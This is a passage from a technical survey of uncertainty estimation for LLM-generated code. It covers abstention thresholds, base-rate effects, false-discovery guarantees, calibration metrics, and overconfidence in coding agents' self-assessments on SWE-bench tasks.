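Changing the description and sampling again helps identify why the programs disagree. If a user adds "in the Gregorian calendar" and the programs stop disagreeing about 1900, the unspecified calendar was probably the cause. If they still disagree about 2000, the model probably hasn't reliably learned the 400-year rule. But the added words might also prompt the model to apply a rule it had left out, so this test can't fully separate ambiguity in the description from the model's own errors.

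*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) argues that answers are often unnecessary or misleading for detecting ambiguity, and samples possible meanings of a question instead. This improved detection, but the average AUROC was only 0.633. The method also depends on the model generating the meaning the user intended.

A separate measure of ambiguity can still be useful. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that adding such a measure to uncertainty scores improved error prediction for every model and score it tested. Those experiments used questions in English, and the method needs training examples that people have labelled as ambiguous or clear. For coding agents, *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) separates task ambiguity from variation between runs and from a forecasting model's lack of knowledge. It validates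 this separation on synthetic data but presents it as a way to organise the analysis, not as a solved problem.

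## When can a score be trusted to decide whether to answer?

To use an uncertainty score to decide whether to answer, someone has to pick a threshold. They compute the score on tasks with known answers and look for a threshold that accepts enough correct programs and few enough wrong ones. On a new task, the system returns a program if its uncertainty is below the threshold and abstains otherwise. This rule can be unsafe even if the score ranks programs well, because the share of accepted programs that are wrong also depends on how often the model writes correct ones.

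### The same threshold on harder tasks

Suppose a threshold accepts 77 per cent of correct programs and 10 per cent of wrong ones. The table applies it to 1,000 tasks.

| Model is right | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Share of accepted programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 693 | 10 | 1.4% |
| 50% of the time | 385 | 50 | 11% |
| 20% of the time | 154 | 80 | 34% |

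The AUROC can be the same in all three rows because it compares correct programs with wrong ones and does not depend on how many there are of each. GPT-4o-mini's database queries come close to the last row. Bouchard and colleagues found that functional entropy ranked them with an AUROC of 0.84, although only 21 per cent were right. They advise switching to a better model in such cases instead of filtering the output of a weak one.

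A score is hard to evaluate when the model rarely fails. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 95 per cent of the easy LiveCodeBench tasks, and DSDE, the distance-based score for the program shown to the user, had an AUROC of 0.48 across all the easy tasks. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* attributes this to the small number of failures, since the ranking of a few programs can then change the AUROC a lot. This benchmark therefore can't show whether DSDE would catch the failures in the other 5 per cent.

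### Choosing a threshold and keeping it valid

Choosing a threshold and measuring its errors on the same tasks will make its error rate look too low, as with the zero-error thresholds for functional clustering. Cross-validation avoids this by choosing the threshold on some tasks and testing it on the rest.

*Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* tested a threshold for accepting GPT-4o-mini's programs on LiveCodeBench, in five rounds. The researchers chose the threshold that gave the most right decisions while accepting at most 5 per cent of the wrong programs. On held-out tasks, it accepted 6.4 per cent of the wrong programs on average, slightly over the limit even though the tasks came from the same benchmark. The rule made the right decision on 74.5 per cent of tasks.

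GPT-4o-mini solved 49 per cent of the tasks, so those figures imply that the rule accepted about 55 per cent of the correct programs and that about 11 per cent of the programs it accepted were wrong. A reader who took "5 per cent" as the chance that a returned program was wrong would have underestimated it by half. If the model had solved only 20 per cent of the tasks and the acceptance rates had stayed the same, 32 per cent of the accepted programs would have been wrong.

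The acceptance rates at a fixed threshold can also change, because a new model version, a different temperature or a longer prompt shifts the scores. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* applied entropy thresholds learned on one dataset to HumanEval to decide when a model should decode more carefully. Two of the three models did worse than with greedy decoding, and the paper suggests that the thresholds did not suit the new data. Anyone who relies on a threshold therefore needs a steady supply of newly labelled tasks to check it.

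### A guarantee on the share of wrong answers

Statistical methods can use a set of labelled tasks to put a limit on the false discovery rate, which is the share of returned programs that are wrong. *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation* (Jeong, Kim and Park, 2025) applies this idea to code.

Their labels come from fuzzing. For each calibration task, a fuzzer runs the reference solution on many mutated inputs and records the outputs, which gives at least 600 tests. The method needs reference solutions only for the calibration tasks, not for the new tasks it is later used on.

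A program counts as correct if it would pass at least a fraction 1 − α of the tests that the fuzzer could generate. The main experiments set α to 0.35, so a program can fail up to 35 per cent of the tests and still count as correct. The true pass rate is unknown, so the method runs tests until the results establish with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is at least 65 per cent, or until it has run 150 tests. Seven passes in a row are enough, because a program with a pass rate below 65 per cent would pass seven in a row less than 5 per cent of the time.

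Counting a program as correct when it fails up to 30 per cent of its tests is a very loose standard for some tasks. Only 97 years in every 400 are leap years, so a function that always answers "not a leap year" is right for 76 per cent of random years and would count as correct. On APPS, GPT-4o's success rate was 48 per cent when a program had to pass every generated test and 58 per cent under the looser standard. About one in six of the programs that met the looser standard therefore failed at least one test.

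The method then chooses the threshold as follows:

1. Score every calibration program. The default score is the average log-probability per token.
2. Try a threshold and count the wrong programs among those it accepts.
3. Compute an upper confidence limit on the true share of wrong programs, and add 5 percentage points because some labels may be wrong.
4. If the result is below the target, try a more permissive threshold. Otherwise, try a stricter one.
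5. Keep the most permissive threshold that met the target.

The search halves the remaining range each time, so 1,000 calibration tasks require ten attempts. Each attempt could by chance set the limit too low, so the method divides its allowed failure probability, normally 10 per cent, by the number of attempts. With 1,000 calibration tasks and a threshold that accepts 100 programs, all correct, the upper limit is 4.5 per cent. The allowance for bad labels raises it to 9.5 per cent.

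Jeong and colleagues prove that the true share of wrong answers is at or below the computed limit for at least 90 per cent of the calibration sets one might draw. If no threshold meets the user's target, the method reports the lowest limit it found, which may be far above that target.

The proof requires the calibration tasks and the new tasks to be independent draws from the same distribution, so it does not cover the drift described above. It also assumes that the number of tests per program is set in advance. If the same tests decide both when to stop and how to label the program, a wrong program gets many chances to look acceptable, and more than 5 per cent of such programs may receive the wrong label.

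### How many answers the guarantee costs

Tighter targets quickly become expensive. For DeepSeek-R1, Jeong and colleagues report these averages:

| Target for wrong answers | Tasks answered | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 100% | 23.4% |
| 30% | 99.5% | 23.3% |
| 25% | 77.8% | 18.3% |
| 20% | 51.5% | 13.2% |
| 15% | 7.6% | 4.3% |

With GPT-4o on APPS and a target error rate of 30 per cent, the method answered 34 per cent of the tasks and got 22 per cent of those wrong, compared with 43 per cent without selection. On HumanEval, GPT-4o was wrong only 21 per cent of the time without selection, well within the target, yet the method withheld 84 per cent of its programs. This is probably because the calibration set had only about 130 tasks. With so few, the upper limit on the error rate for accepting every program is about 30 per cent, and the allowance for bad labels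 raises it to 35 per cent, above the target.

The method could not reach the target for CodeLlama. Jeong and colleagues attribute this to a poorly calibrated score, but the low base rate of correct programs would have made the target hard to reach with any score. Only about 7 per cent of CodeLlama's APPS programs were correct, even when a program could fail 30 per cent of its tests and still count as correct. To reduce the share of wrong programs among those accepted to 30 per cent, a threshold would have to be about 30 times as likely to accept a correct program as a wrong one.

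Jeong and colleagues built a stronger score by averaging the token score with the share of extra tests that the program passed. With this score, GPT-3.5-Turbo's wrong answers on MBPP fell from 49 to 15 per cent, and it still answered 58 per cent of the tasks. The score would not be available in ordinary use, because the expected outputs of the extra tests came from the reference solution, which a user with a new task does not have.

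### Calibrated confidence

With a calibrated score, users can see the risk in each answer, so they can set different thresholds without repeating the calibration. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (2024), by Spiess and colleagues, was an early study of calibration for code. According to Bouchard and colleagues' summary of it, confidence computed from token probabilities was better calibrated than confidence that models stated in words. A common way to correct poor calibration is Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve. According to *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), earlier work found this sufficient for most code tasks, but not for program repair.

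A confidence score can have a low calibration error and still be useless for deciding which answers to trust. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) compares an agent that gives every piece of work a confidence of 0.7 with one that gives correct work 0.95 and incorrect work 0.3. If 70 per cent of the work is correct, the first agent has a calibration error of 0 and the second has one of 0.125, although only the second agent's scores help anyone decide what to trust. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates correct from incorrect work. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, so lower is better. The first agent scores 0.21 and the second 0.03.

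Bouchard and colleagues measured both for their scores. For comparison, the table also gives the Brier score from always guessing the model's success rate *p*, which would be *p*(1 − *p*).

| Language and model | Model is right | Constant guess | Length-normalised sequence probability | Minimum token negentropy | Functional entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 0.082 | 0.078 | 0.371 | 0.104 |
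| Python, GPT-4o-mini | 51% | 0.250 | 0.348 | 0.198 | 0.152 |
| Java, GPT-4o-mini | 56% | 0.246 | 0.383 | 0.245 | 0.254 |
| SQL, GPT-4o-mini | 21% | 0.166 | 0.627 | 0.225 | 0.129 |

Functional entropy clearly beats the constant guess for GPT-4o-mini on Python and SQL, but does slightly worse than the guess for that model on Java and for Gemini 2.5 Pro on Python. Its calibration error ranged from 0.04 to 0.15 on Python, 0.07 to 0.19 on SQL, and 0.16 to 0.22 on Java. Bouchard and colleagues describe these scores as often reliable enough to read as probabilities without adjustment. That holds for some models on Python, but an average gap of 0.2 is too large for a decision that depends on the difference between 70 and 90 per cent.

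Sequence probability can be well calibrated by coincidence. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on Python, it had the lowest calibration error of all the scores, 0.015, but its AUROC was 0.58. Sequence probability is high for almost every program, and this model is nearly always right, so the average score matches the model's accuracy. For GPT-4o-mini, which is right about half the time, its calibration error was 0.352.

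### Running costs

*Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* timed four methods on LiveCodeBench tasks with GPT-4o-mini. Each method spent about 3 seconds sampling programs.

| Method | Largest cost besides sampling | Total per task |
|---|---|---|
| SDE or DSDE, ten test inputs | Running programs, 2.7 s | 5.7 s |
| HonestCoder | Extra model computation, 7 s | 11 s |
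| Semantic entropy with a language-model judge | Extra model computation, 10 s | 13 s |
| DiffTrust, 1,000 test inputs | Running programs, 20 s | 27 s |

The gap between the first and last rows comes mostly from the number of inputs, which a user can change. DiffTrust needs many inputs to estimate incoherence precisely, but a rule for abstaining may not need that precision. With three programs and three inputs, DSDE took about 2 seconds and lost little accuracy.

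### Using a score to trigger another attempt

A system could also try again when uncertainty is high. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* tested this with three models of 1.3 to 3 billion parameters, on 31 HumanEval problems and 155 BigCodeBench tasks. The paper first compared five signals: average token entropy, confidence stated in words, average entropy over several rewordings of the prompt, a score called P(True), and semantic entropy probes. P(True) correlated most strongly with correctness for two of the three models, at 0.84 and 0.78. But P(True) is an oracle rather than an uncertainty score, because it is the share of sampled programs that pass the real tests.

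A semantic entropy probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether its samples would disagree. To train the probes, the researchers sampled several programs per task, grouped them by symbolic execution and labelled each task as high or low entropy. Once trained, a probe needs only one pass through the model. The probes predicted the entropy label with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.89, depending on the model and on whether they read the activations from before or after the model wrote the program. The correlation with correctness was weaker, between −0.20 and −0.48. At best, a probe reproduces the entropy it was trained on, which is low when all the samples share the same mistake.

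The main experiment started with a program generated by greedy decoding and compared two rules for replacing it. Both rules drew new programs, with up to five attempts. One stopped when the probe's uncertainty fell below a threshold, and the other when a program passed the tests. The table gives the change in the number of tasks solved.

| Model | HumanEval, probe | HumanEval, tests | BigCodeBench, probe | BigCodeBench, tests |
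|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −3 | +2 | −5 | +15 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | −1 | +2 | −6 | +12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | −1 | +8 | +9 | +31 |

The paper concludes that weak uncertainty signals are harmful as triggers. The counts support a milder conclusion, since the probe rule lost seven tasks in total out of 558, and one HumanEval task is worth 3 percentage points. Still, the rule gained nothing overall and took 2.5 to 4.6 times as long as a single greedy answer. A weak trigger often fires on programs that are already correct, and a random replacement may be wrong.

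The comparison with tests is also of limited use, because the second rule apparently stops on the same tests that measure success and so can only improve the result. The improvement is what a perfect checker would add, and a user without trusted tests cannot expect the same. The paper's suggestion to use a score that takes little compute to decide when to run a check that takes more is sensible, but these experiments do not test it.

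### Coding agents and whole repositories

A coding agent works on a repository, the files that make up a software project. It reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps, then submits a set of changes called a patch. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 such tasks in Python, with hidden tests that check each patch. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) reports that 18 models solved between 64.0 and 89.4 per cent of the tasks they attempted. With the threshold from the first example, 7 per cent of accepted patches would be wrong at the lowest of these success rates and 1.5 per cent at the highest.

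Getting such a threshold is harder when each sample is a whole agent run. Runs on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, take up to about 15 minutes, so ten samples would take up to two and a half hours of agent time, compared with 3 seconds for ten short programs. Researchers do sometimes run this many samples. *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026) used 16 runs for each of the 500 tasks, or 8,000 runs per model.

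A second obstacle is comparing the patches. A patch may touch several files and change a database or a configuration, so there is no single function to call with a list of inputs. Most of the selection methods in *A Single Patch Is Not Enough* (2026) compare whole patches as text, for example by voting for identical patches or choosing the one that shares the most tokens with the others. They therefore have the same false splits and false merges as other text comparisons.

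*Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit* (2026) compares patches by which parts of the model process them, instead of comparing their text. It uses mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The model makes four attempts at a task, then processes each finished patch again. The method records which experts process the least probable quarter of the patch's tokens, and submits the patch whose record agrees most with the others. This takes one extra pass through the model per patch and doesn't require running the code. Like the early work on clustering programs, the method uses agreement to choose an answer, and a system would still need a threshold to decide when not to answer.

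### Asking agents about their own work

Asking the model how likely the run is to succeed takes less compute. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested this on 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks with three leading models of the time. A separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before the run, during it, or after reading the finished patch. In a fourth version, the agent had to look for bugs in the patch before giving its estimate.

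| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after the run | AUROC before the run | AUROC after | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Estimates made before the run ranked tasks slightly better than those made after it, even though the later agent had more information. The differences are within the margin of error for 100 tasks, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewing agent. In one case, an agent estimated before the run that a change to a web browser had a 45 per cent chance of success, because it could not confirm a setting's exact name. The reviewing agent raised the estimate to 82 per cent after reading the patch, but the patch failed.

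A threshold on these estimates would be unsafe. Ordinary reviewers gave 72 per cent of the failing patches a confidence of at least 0.7. When reviewers looked for bugs, this share fell to 45 per cent, but the cost of a review rose from 23 to 52 cents. Confidence fell during 97 per cent of Claude's runs and 71 per cent of GPT's, but it fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones.

Recalibration removes the overconfidence without making the estimates much more useful. Platt scaling cut GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, but it cannot raise the model's AUROC, which remains 0.58. The corrected estimates must lie close to 35 per cent for most tasks, so they give the user little information about any particular patch. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found agents overconfident under all three of its methods, though it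 describes their estimates as usable for ranking. The models Kaddour and colleagues tested date from late 2025, and newer models may judge their own work better.

Agents also struggle to recognise when they should do nothing. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) gave them 200 SWE-bench Verified issues that someone had already fixed, and none of the agents reliably left the code alone. Prompting them to check first and then abstain helped considerably, but it also made them abstain too often when the code contained an incorrect earlier patch.

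Tests that the agent runs on its own patch are a more promising signal. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) used them to decide when to stop Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, in the agent program SWE-agent. Stopping at the first passed test cut the cost by 60 per cent but lowered the success rate by 5.4 percentage points. The paper then used a statistical procedure for limiting risk to select a stricter rule, which was to stop after four passes on the same patch. This rule cut the cost by about a third on each of two sets of tasks and lowered the success rate by at most 0.6 percentage points.

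The right stopping rule depended on the program around the model. In 7 to 9 per cent of SWE-agent runs that passed a self-test, the patch was still wrong when it passed, and the agent later corrected it. With the same model in a simpler program, mini-SWE-agent, this happened in 2 to 6 per cent of such runs. A stopping rule calibrated in mini-SWE-agent could therefore cut off useful work in SWE-agent.
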